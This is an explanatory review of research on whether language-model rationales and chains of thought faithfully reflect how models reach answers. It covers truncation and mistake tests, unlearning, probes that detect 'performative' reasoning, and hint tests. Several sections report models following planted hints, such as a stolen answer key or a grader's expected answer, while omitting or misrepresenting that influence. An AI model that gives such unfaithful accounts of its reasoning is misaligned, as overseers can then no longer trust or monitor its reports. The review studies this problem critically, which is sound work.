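# Model-generated rationales: whether they justify language-model answers, and what makes a rationale ambiguous

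## What is a model-generated rationale, and what would make it a justification?

A model-generated rationale is text that a language model writes to explain or support its answer. A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A model asked "Is 91 prime?" may answer "no" and give the rationale that 7 × 13 = 91. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) contrasts free-text rationales like this one with extractive rationales, which only highlight the words of the question that mattered for the answer. A free-text rationale can include facts that are not in the question, such as the factors of 91, but it can also include false statements.

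Many people who work with language models treat model-generated rationales as a view of how the model works. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain of thought, a rationale that the model writes before its answer and can use in reaching it. They estimate that 217 of the papers rested a central claim on the assumption that the rationale reflects the model's internal computation. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. Barez and colleagues think this assumption is unsafe without further checks. Whether they are right depends partly on how the model produces a rationale and partly on what a reader wants from it.

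### How models produce rationales

A rationale can come before the answer, after it, or from a different model. The order matters because a language model generates each piece of text from all the text before it. If the model gives its rationale first, it draws the rationale r from P(r | q), where q is the question, and then draws the answer a from P(a | q, r), so the rationale is part of the input to the answer. If the model answers first, it draws the answer from P(a | q) and then the rationale from P(r | q, a), so the answer is part of the input to the rationale. Such a rationale is called post-hoc, and it comes too late to have contributed to the answer.

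A user can prompt a model to produce a chain of thought by asking for step-by-step thinking or showing it a few worked examples, and training can make it do so by default. Producing a rationale can alter the decision it accompanies. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports that, in an experiment on affordable housing, asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the choices studied. The experiment covered only three models, and the direction of the change differed among them.

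A post-hoc rationale raises a different worry. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), a model asked why it gave an answer generates more text, with its earlier answer as part of the input, rather than printing a trace of its internal activity. The new text gives reasons that would make the answer make sense. For 91, those reasons concern the number and its factors, and they may be correct about the number while carrying no information about the model. A post-hoc rationale can still match the process that produced the answer, but the order of events does not ensure that it does.

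The remaining arrangement, a pipeline, divides the work between two models. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes one for multiple-choice questions. A model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) writes a separate rationale for each answer choice, including the wrong ones. A much smaller model then reads the question with each rationale, scores each choice, and picks the one with the highest score. The pipeline uses a rationale per choice because a single rationale often gives the answer away, in which case the first model in effect determines the answer. The design relies on true supporting facts being hard to find for a false answer.

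Some stricter pipelines hide the question from the second model, so that the answer can come only from the rationale. Researchers have called such systems faithful by construction. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, found two weaknesses in the idea. In one of their examples, the question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human-written rationale, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", was meant to be read with the question, so a model that sees only the rationale and the choices has a different and odder task. On one set of commonsense questions, a model working from human-written rationales alone chose correctly 69 percent of the time, against 81 percent for a model that also saw the question. The second,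 more basic weakness is that the first model must already have chosen an answer, at least implicitly, to write a rationale for it. The pipeline guarantees that the second model's answer comes from the rationale, but it doesn't show how the first model reached its own answer.

Two kinds of training shape all of these texts. In fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on a smaller set of examples to make the outputs they want more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Neither method ordinarily compares the rationale with the computation behind the answer. Narang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give labels and explanations together, and warned that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" (quoted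 by Wiegreffe and colleagues).

Much of what models learn about explaining comes from human explanations, which people give in order to be understood. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) had three raters examine 200 responses by the model GPT-4. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of them, and in 86 of those they also found illustrative material such as examples. Kunz and Kuhlmann illustrate this kind of material with someone who answers "What is 12/4?" by saying that a pizza cut into twelve pieces gives four people three pieces each. The pizza helps the listener understand the answer, but it probably doesn't describe how anyone does the division.

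### Faithful, plausible and sound

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction between convincing and accurate explanations. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. Researchers already used both terms, but they often conflated them or left unclear which they were measuring. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this confusion dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be the worst kind the judge could get.

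Nobody can therefore establish that an explanation is faithful by reading it. People who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one, so their ratings measure plausibility. Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although the highlighting is unrelated to how the system works.

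What a model's "reasoning process" is, and how anyone could compare two of them, is harder to say. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed definition in the literature, only tests that rest on three unstated assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

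They set out these assumptions without defending them, and the first is false if taken literally. A program that tests a number for divisors and a program that looks it up in a list of primes can agree on every number up to a thousand. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that all three assumptions fit today's language models badly. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, removing a comma can change its answer, and it may draw on stored knowledge and ignore the input that a test manipulates. The assumptions are at best working approximations, and a test that relies on one of them is unreliable where that assumption fails.

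Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies the process it describes, so a determined critic will always find a case where the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. Similarly, Barez and colleagues say a chain of thought should identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combined to produce the answer, but need not spell out every internal computation.

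A rationale is sound when its statements are true and its steps establish the answer, just as an argument in logic is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Soundness therefore depends on the subject matter, not on what the model did. Barez and colleagues use the word somewhat differently. They list soundness as one of four conditions for a faithful chain of thought, along with the causal relevance of the steps, the dependence of the answer on them, and completeness. But they add that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because the model may itself reason incorrectly. This is a good reason to separate soundness from faithfulness, since an accurate account of a model's reasoning will include any mistakes in it.

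### Is 91 prime?

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. The rationale "7 × 13 = 91" is sound because anyone can check the multiplication, and it shows that 91 is not prime, so the right answer is "no". Whether the rationale is faithful depends on how the model reached that answer. Suppose the statement that 91 is not prime appeared often in its training text, and the model recalled it, then added the factors because explanations of this sort usually contain them. The rationale would then be sound but unfaithful. If the model had instead found the factor 7 and its answer depended on that, the same words would be faithful.

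Barez and colleagues recount how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table, with entries for sums such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60", alongside other features that did calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught at school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is sound and gives 95, but the description omits the lookup, so Barez and colleagues class the case as a failure of completeness.

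Now take the rationale "Numbers ending in 1 are never prime." The answer it supports is still right, but the rationale is unsound because the rule is false. Of the nine two-digit numbers that end in 1, five are prime (11, 31, 41, 61 and 71). The rationale could well be faithful, if the model used the rule, and some readers may find it plausible because it resembles the correct rule that no number above 5 ending in 5 is prime. Kunz and Kuhlmann give an arithmetic example in which the answer is wrong too. Someone explains that 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 is 11 because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 1 + 10 = 11. This explanation describes the person's reasoning and may persuade anyone who has forgotten that multiplication comes before addition.

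A third rationale for the same answer is "The user said it was not prime." If a remark by the user influenced the model to answer "no", this rationale is faithful, but it doesn't justify the answer, because the remark gives no way to find a divisor of 91. A similar remark could have led the model to give the same answer about 97, which is prime.

### Explaining an answer and justifying it

The user's remark only explains the answer, while the product 7 × 13 justifies it but may not explain how the model reached it. AI researchers have long recognized this difference. Early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, explained their decisions by printing the rules they had used. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), developers found this inadequate and began to add arguments for the decisions, which researchers credited with getting the systems adopted. The review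 also cautions that justification can turn into persuasion. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), following Biran and Cotton, says that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made.

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the European Union's data protection regulation nor its AI Act defines "explanation" or explicitly requires a justification. The paper defines justifications as reasons that aim to make a decision acceptable to the people it affects. That may be a sensible standard for a university admission, but it is too weak for a question of fact. People can accept the last-digit rule, so their acceptance measures how plausible a reason is.

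Philosophers similarly distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. If a corrupt minister introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the reduction in obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it is not the reason she acted.

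Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, conclude that normative reasons are what matter for automated decisions. They compare the reader of a justification to an appeals court, which examines whether the reasons in a trial judge's opinion hold up, not what privately moved the judge. They allow an exception for evidence that the judge took a bribe, which would be relevant. They also note that justifications are typically not unique, just as several lines of argument can lead to the same ruling.

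Philosophers disagree about whether a good reason can justify a belief that it did not produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* discusses a case from Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer believes that a client is innocent because of a card reading. The lawyer then works out a complicated and correct argument for the client's innocence, but feelings about the case are so strong that only faith in the cards can sustain the belief. Lehrer held that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing, since the belief rests entirely on the cards. A model that recalls that 91 is not prime and then writes out the factors is in a similar position to the lawyer. The dispute, however, concerns the lawyer's own belief. A colleague who reads and understands the argument has a good reason to believe that the client is innocent,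 whatever the lawyer's belief rests on.

A rationale must meet two requirements to be a trustworthy justification, and each matters to a different reader. Someone who wants to know whether the answer is right needs a sound rationale and the ability to check it. It doesn't matter to this reader whether the model factorised 91 or remembered its factors. Someone who wants to know how the model decides needs a faithful rationale, because only a faithful one helps predict how the model will handle other questions. For example, a developer who takes "7 × 13 = 91" as a sign that the model can find factors may rely on the model to factorise 8,633 (89 × 97), which it is much less likely to have seen before.

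Readers who cannot check an argument themselves, such as a patient given a diagnosis or a judge given a prediction about a defendant, have to rely partly on how the model reaches its answers. It therefore matters to them whether the rationale describes that process faithfully, even if they only want to know whether this one answer is right. A plausible rationale can satisfy these readers even when its argument is unsound and it misdescribes how the model reached the answer.

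## Does the answer depend on the rationale?

When a model writes a rationale before its answer, researchers can test whether the answer depends on that text. They alter the rationale, have the model answer the same question using the altered version, and count how often the answer changes. Such tests cover only part of faithfulness, because a rationale can influence the answer and still leave out something else that influenced it.

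### Altering the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four alterations that later studies have reused. Suppose a model asked "Is 91 prime?" writes: "If 91 is not prime, it has a prime factor below 10. It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. But 7 × 13 = 91. So 91 is not prime." The four alterations would then work as follows:

- Truncation cuts the rationale after one of its sentences, for example before the factor 7 appears, and the model answers from what is left.
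- For an inserted mistake, a second model rewrites one sentence wrongly, perhaps as "7 × 13 = 81". The first model continues the rationale from there and then answers.
- For a paraphrase, another model rewords the beginning of the rationale without seeing the question, and the first model continues from the new wording.
- Filler replaces the whole rationale with rows of dots.

If cutting the rationale short or corrupting it leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have determined the answer before it finished writing. Replacing the rationale with filler tests whether its length alone affects the answer, since a model performs more computation when it has more text to process and might use that computation for reasoning that it never writes down. Paraphrasing the rationale would disrupt any information encoded in its wording rather than its meaning.

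Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had fine-tuned as an assistant. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 rationales per question, averaging four sentences each. In the truncation and mistake tests, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the rationale came before the cut or the mistake. The scores below are the areas above those curves, so a score of 0 means the answer never changed.

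| Question set | Truncation score | Mistake score | Correct without rationale | Correct with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
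| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The rationale changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on the three science sets and more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems. One algebra problem asks what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, given that 30 percent own at least one and 24 percent of those own four or more. The correct answer is 7.2 percent. After an inserted mistake changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. It evidently used the altered text, since the correct option was slightly closer to 6.

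Answers can also depend on rationales that do little or nothing to improve accuracy. Rationales barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, yet LogiQA had the second-highest scores on both tests. On HellaSwag, they lowered accuracy by almost five points but still changed some answers.

Filler of any length did not raise accuracy, and it lowered accuracy slightly on some question sets. Paraphrased rationales gave about the same accuracy as the originals. So the benefit of a rationale for this model probably came neither from extra computation alone nor from a code hidden in the wording.

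The low scores on school science partly reflect how easy the questions were. When a model answers 96 percent of them correctly without a rationale, a rationale can change few of its answers. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern across models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a rationale more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On sums, whose difficulty the researchers could control, models relied on the rationale less when they were larger and when the sums were easier. The researchers suggest that anyone who needs faithful rationales may have to choose a less capable model.

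### Newer models

According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without writing down the steps when their base models predict text better or when their architecture is changed in certain ways, which should make their answers depend less on rationales. The studies that repeated the alteration tests on recent models report very uneven results, and some of their numbers are hard to believe.

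*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compares answers given after a rationale with answers given without one, on 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The two answers differed 54 percent of the time for GPT-5.2, 44 percent for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When Mehta drew five rationales per problem instead of one, the figure for Claude rose to 89 percent. Drawing more rationales in the same way should not change the average much. A jump this large suggests that the measurement is unstable, although Mehta treats it as a real effect of drawing more samples.

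Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of the rationale at a time. They call a sentence necessary if the answer changes without it, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when only that sentence remains. On GSM8K, deleting a sentence changed the answer 87.5 percent of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90 percent of the time for two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The figure was 8.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 4.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. However, xAI had not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, so they used the model's behaviour to class it among those without such training. Grok-4 is therefore not independent evidence for their explanation.

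The results for o4-mini raise a more serious problem. In one task, classifying short film reviews as positive or negative, o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6 percent of the time when given a single sentence of its rationale. Guessing would match it about half the time. Losing most of the rationale does not explain a result so far below chance. It seems more likely that o4-mini often failed to return a readable answer to the altered text, and that the analysis counted these failures as changed answers.

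The same doubt applies to Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, the most striking case in the study. Kimi answered 96 percent of the arithmetic problems correctly with a rationale and 2 percent without one, yet deleting any single sentence changed its answer only about 1 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding", meaning that the model needs a rationale but no particular step of it. They tried three prompts for direct answers to rule out a formatting problem, and Kimi scored 0 percent on the film reviews with all three. Because each film-review question has only two options, a score of 0 percent looks much more like a formatting failure than an inability to answer.

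### What a surviving or changed answer shows

The scaffolding pattern is possible in principle, regardless of what went wrong with Kimi. A rationale might contain the sentences "7 × 13 = 91", "So 7 divides 91" and "So 91 has a factor other than 1 and itself." Any two of these are enough to recover the conclusion. Deleting sentences one at a time would therefore give each a score of zero, even if the model relied on all three together.

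A rationale can accurately describe something the model did even if deleting the entire rationale leaves the answer unchanged. For example, a model asked whether 91 is prime may both recall that it is not and find its factors. If either is enough to produce the answer, blocking the other changes nothing. The model might also carry out the missing steps internally when it has no text to read. The unchanged answer shows only that the model could do without the written text on that question, which is useful to know for anyone hoping to control or check the answer through the text.

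A changed answer is just as ambiguous, because an inserted mistake can mislead a model that did not rely on the original text. For example, a model that originally answered from memory may follow the inserted "7 × 13 = 81" and conclude that 91 is prime. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to the mistake test.

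The answer may also respond to features of the text other than its reasons. Mehta's direct prompt asked for "ONLY the final numeric answer", and Mehta acknowledges that this instruction could alter how the model handles the problem. Shortening or rewriting part of a rationale changes its length or wording as well as its reasons. The filler and paraphrase tests are the natural controls for these effects, but Lanham and colleagues ran them on one model from 2023 and compared overall accuracy, which can stay the same while some answers become right and others become wrong. Some answers would change even with the rationale left intact, since models often vary from one attempt to the next. Frequent answer changes after an edit are good evidence of dependence on the stated reasons only if harmless edits to the same rationales change the same model's answers much less often.

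### Looking inside the model

When a model gives its answer before its rationale, altering the rationale cannot show whether the answer depends on it. In a 2021 paper, Wiegreffe and colleagues instead tested whether the answer and the rationale had a common origin in the model. They fine-tuned T5, a model with 220 million parameters (small by current standards), to give an answer followed by an explanation. In their "robustness equivalence" test, they added random noise to the model's internal representation of the question and checked whether the answer and the rationale broke down at the same level of noise. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, T5 still answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at low levels of noise. At higher levels, the answer and explanation broke down together, and the model eventually produced strings such as "a indigestion: a indigestion".

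Their other test, "feature importance agreement", checked whether the answer and the rationale depended on the same words in the question. When they hid the words to which the answer was most sensitive and retrained the model, the rationales got worse by more than when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered to the rationale likewise made the answers less accurate. T5 passed both tests on all three sets of questions, but Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Two unrelated processes that read the same question might also pass, because both would fail if noise made the question unreadable, and both would probably depend on its most informative words.

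Tutek and colleagues went further and altered the knowledge stored in the model, because a model can still recall "7 × 13 = 91" after the equation is deleted from a text. They had a model write a rationale and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a separate copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less probable, a method called unlearning. They then asked each altered copy for an answer without any rationale. If the answer changed, they concluded that the sentence expressed something the model had used. To check that the training had not just damaged the model, they also gave the altered copies unrelated questions from the same set, and on average about 95 percent or more of those answers stayed the same.

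The experiments covered four models with at most 8 billion parameters and four question sets. Unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer on 22 to 71 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake in the text. The altered models usually wrote different rationales too. When the answer had changed, another model classified the new rationale as supporting a different answer in 67 to 94 percent of cases.

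Tutek and colleagues give three possible explanations for an answer that does not change after unlearning: the unlearning failed, the rationale is unfaithful, or the model used several valid lines of reasoning and lost only one. They therefore regard their figures as a lower limit on how often rationales are faithful. The figures are too generous in one respect, because they counted a rationale as faithful if unlearning any of its sentences changed the answer, even a sentence that merely stated the answer. Training a model to find "So 91 is not prime" improbable could change its answer regardless of how it reached that answer. The method also applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a rationale, which excludes the cases where the rationale most obviously made a difference.

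In the study, people also rated how well individual sentences supported the answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those sentences, so how plausible a step seems to readers is a poor guide to how much it matters to the model's answer.

### When does the model settle on its answer?

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated when a model's answer becomes fixed. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations which of four options the model would finally choose. They applied the probes throughout the rationales of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. For comparison, they cut the rationales short and made the model answer immediately. As a second comparison, they had another model read each unfinished rationale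 and report which answer, if any, the rationale had reached.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes predicted the final answer well from the start of the rationale, long before the model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the reading model improved over the rationale, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its rationales lagged somewhat behind its activations even on hard questions.

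Boppana and colleagues call a rationale performative if it reads as though the model is working out an answer it is already confident of. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90 percent throughout. The same was true of 215 of the 522 MMLU rationales they examined. Signs of doubt, such as backtracking or reconsidering, appeared about half as often per step in these rationales as in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such signs are genuine when they appear, but many still appeared in rationales where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout.

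However, the answer a probe detects early is not always final. When DeepSeek-R1 worked out what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe was 90 percent confident of an answer based on Python 2 after the model had considered each option. The model then identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. The later text mattered much less for most MMLU questions. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 percent confidence, the model kept 97 percent of its accuracy and generated 68 percent less text.

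### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that don't require a new experiment for each kind of task. They start from the idea that information relevant to the answer should travel from the question to the rationale and from there to the answer, without a shortcut around the rationale. With Q for the question, including anything else in the prompt, R for the rationale and A for the answer, they set three requirements:

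- The rationale is sufficient if H(A | R) is low. This is the entropy of the answer given the rationale, meaning the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read only the rationale.
- It is complete if I(Q; A | R) is close to zero. This is the information that the question still provides about the answer once the rationale is known.
- It is necessary if changing R changes A.

These requirements are independent. The rationale "7 × 13 = 91" is sufficient because it shows that 91 is not prime. It is incomplete if a user's remark also influenced the model's answer of "no", and unnecessary if the model would have answered "no" without it.

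To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model predict the answer from the rationale. They tried two ways of measuring completeness and necessity. The first blocks the model's access to part of the text while it answers and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, to measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift. Blocking the question gives D(p(A | Q, R) ‖ p(A | R)), which should be small if the rationale is complete. Blocking the rationale gives D(p(A | Q, R) ‖ p(A | Q)), which should be large if the rationale is necessary. The second uses gradients, which measure how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in the model's representation of each word, and compares the question's share of this sensitivity with the rationale's.

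Jia and colleagues tested the measures on two models, using questions in which a planted hint had changed the model's answer. According to a panel of four other models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of its rationales, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3 percent. Good measures should therefore rate Qwen as more faithful. The entropy and gradient measures did, but the divergence measure of necessity rated the DeepSeek model as more faithful. In a model that was almost certain of its answers, the divergence measure of completeness varied erratically with the small amount of uncertainty left.

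The check is weak, since a measure with no value would rank two models correctly half the time. Mentioning a hint is also evidence of completeness more than of necessity. That may explain the reversed result, because the hint stayed in the question when the researchers blocked the rationale, and a model could still follow it. But the measure that failed is essentially a refined version of Mehta's comparison of answers with and without a rationale. If removing an openly acknowledged influence from the rationale can leave the answer unchanged, a low score on that comparison is poor evidence that the rationale is unfaithful.

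## Does the rationale mention what moved the answer?

Altering a rationale shows only how the words the model wrote affect its answer. To detect an omission from the rationale, researchers need to know of something that influenced the answer. In a hint test, they add that influence to the question themselves.

### How a hint test works

Suppose a researcher asks a model "Is 91 prime?" and gets the baseline answer "no". The researcher asks again, adding a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "yes". If the model still answers "no", the hint had no visible effect and the researcher sets the case aside. If the model switches to "yes", the researcher takes the hint to be the cause and checks whether the new rationale mentions it. The model might write that it defers to the professor, or it might leave the professor out and write "91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so it is prime".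 The score is the share of switched answers whose rationales mention the hint, and most studies call it the model's faithfulness.

The score measures how often a model mentions the hints it follows, not how often it follows hints. A model can score 100 percent while following almost every hint, as long as it mentions each one, and can score zero after following only two hints in a thousand questions if it mentions neither.

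The test also assumes that the hint caused the switch. Models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, and on a question with four options, a random change produces the hinted answer about a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, hinting at a wrong answer, and offering no list of options, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

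### Results since 2023

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted cues in difficult reasoning tasks, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the position of the correct option followed a pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the rationales did not mention the cues.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before a separate final answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their rationales mentioned this less than 2 percent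 of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond and six hints adapted from Chen and colleagues, each pointing to a wrong option. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, for 41,832 runs in all. In 10,276 runs with a hint that added text, the model switched to the hinted option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the thinking text presented the hint as a reason for the answer.

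By this measure, the models mentioned the hint 69.7 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent, and a model that uses about 5 billion parameters at a time scored 84.9 percent. The newer model scored higher in both the DeepSeek and the Qwen families, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

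How often models cited a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so least often when it was a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation (35.5 percent) and most often when it was an answer key obtained without permission (79.4 percent). Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations, whereas admitting deference to a professor or to an earlier answer may conflict with training to reason independently. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation in the wording. The hint about the stolen key included an instruction to use the information, which gave models an obvious reason to mention it.

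Random switching may account for some of the low score for the earlier-conversation hint. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the target option to first place. Models switched to the target in 186 of those 5,976 runs, about 3 percent. The earlier-conversation hint produced 650 switches in the same number of runs. If 186 of them would have happened without the hint, there was no influence to mention in more than a quarter of the rationales, and the mention rate among the rest could be close to 50 percent. The stronger hints produced thousands of switches, so random switching can have distorted their scores only slightly.

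DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost double the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for what counts as a mention.

### How much the score depends on the judge

Young examined that last possibility in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), by applying three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched the thinking text for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, a pipeline, kept those matches and had three language models vote on the remaining cases. The third, the Claude Sonnet 4 judge, was instructed to assess whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The overall mention rates were 74.4, 82.6 and 69.7 percent, respectively.

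| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Mention rate, pipeline | Mention rate, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A stolen answer key gives it | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
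| All five hints | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The word search's reported figure of 74.4 percent is doubtful. Its rates for the five hints, weighted by the number of cases, average about 82 percent, so the reported numbers contain an error. The figures for the pipeline and for Sonnet match their breakdowns, so the comparison between those two is more reliable.

The choice of classifier changes which model ranks first. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline, with 98.9 percent, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 percent. AI2's OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the pipeline to third under Sonnet. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67. These reversals contradict Young's statement in *Lie to Me* that relative rankings "remain stable across both classifiers".

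Most of the disagreement comes from rationales that mention the hint without presenting it as a reason. Typically, the model writes that the professor suggested B, then that it analysed the chemistry carefully and also arrived at B. The word search counts this as a mention because it matches the reference to the professor, while Sonnet treats that reference as incidental and doesn't count it. Of the 2,034 answers that switched to the professor's option, the pipeline alone counted 883 as mentions and Sonnet alone counted 2.

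Young considers both readings defensible, and for someone monitoring a model they may be, because even a bare mention alerts the reader that the prompt contained a hint. But "I also arrive at B" implies that the model reached B independently of the professor. If the model would have chosen another option without the hint, the rationale misrepresents the influence being tested. In that case, Sonnet's standard is closer to faithfulness.

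Sonnet did not always apply the stricter standard. In one case, it classified a model's statement that an answer seemed "most consistent with the expected format" as an implicit reference to the data tag, which is a generous reading of a vague phrase. No person labelled the cases, so the study can show that the classifiers differ but not how often either is right.

### Thinking text and final answers

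Many users see only the final answer, which may come with its own short rationale. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a hint to a wrong answer, searching the thinking text and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. Such words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4 percent of cases, in both places in 32.4 percent, only in the final answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent.

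The models probably conceal less than these numbers suggest. The thinking text often runs to thousands of words, so common search terms such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent" can appear in it for unrelated reasons. Many of the final answers were a single letter, which leaves no room to mention a hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered this way in 447 of 452 cases with the hint about the grader. The prompt had told it to select exactly one answer.

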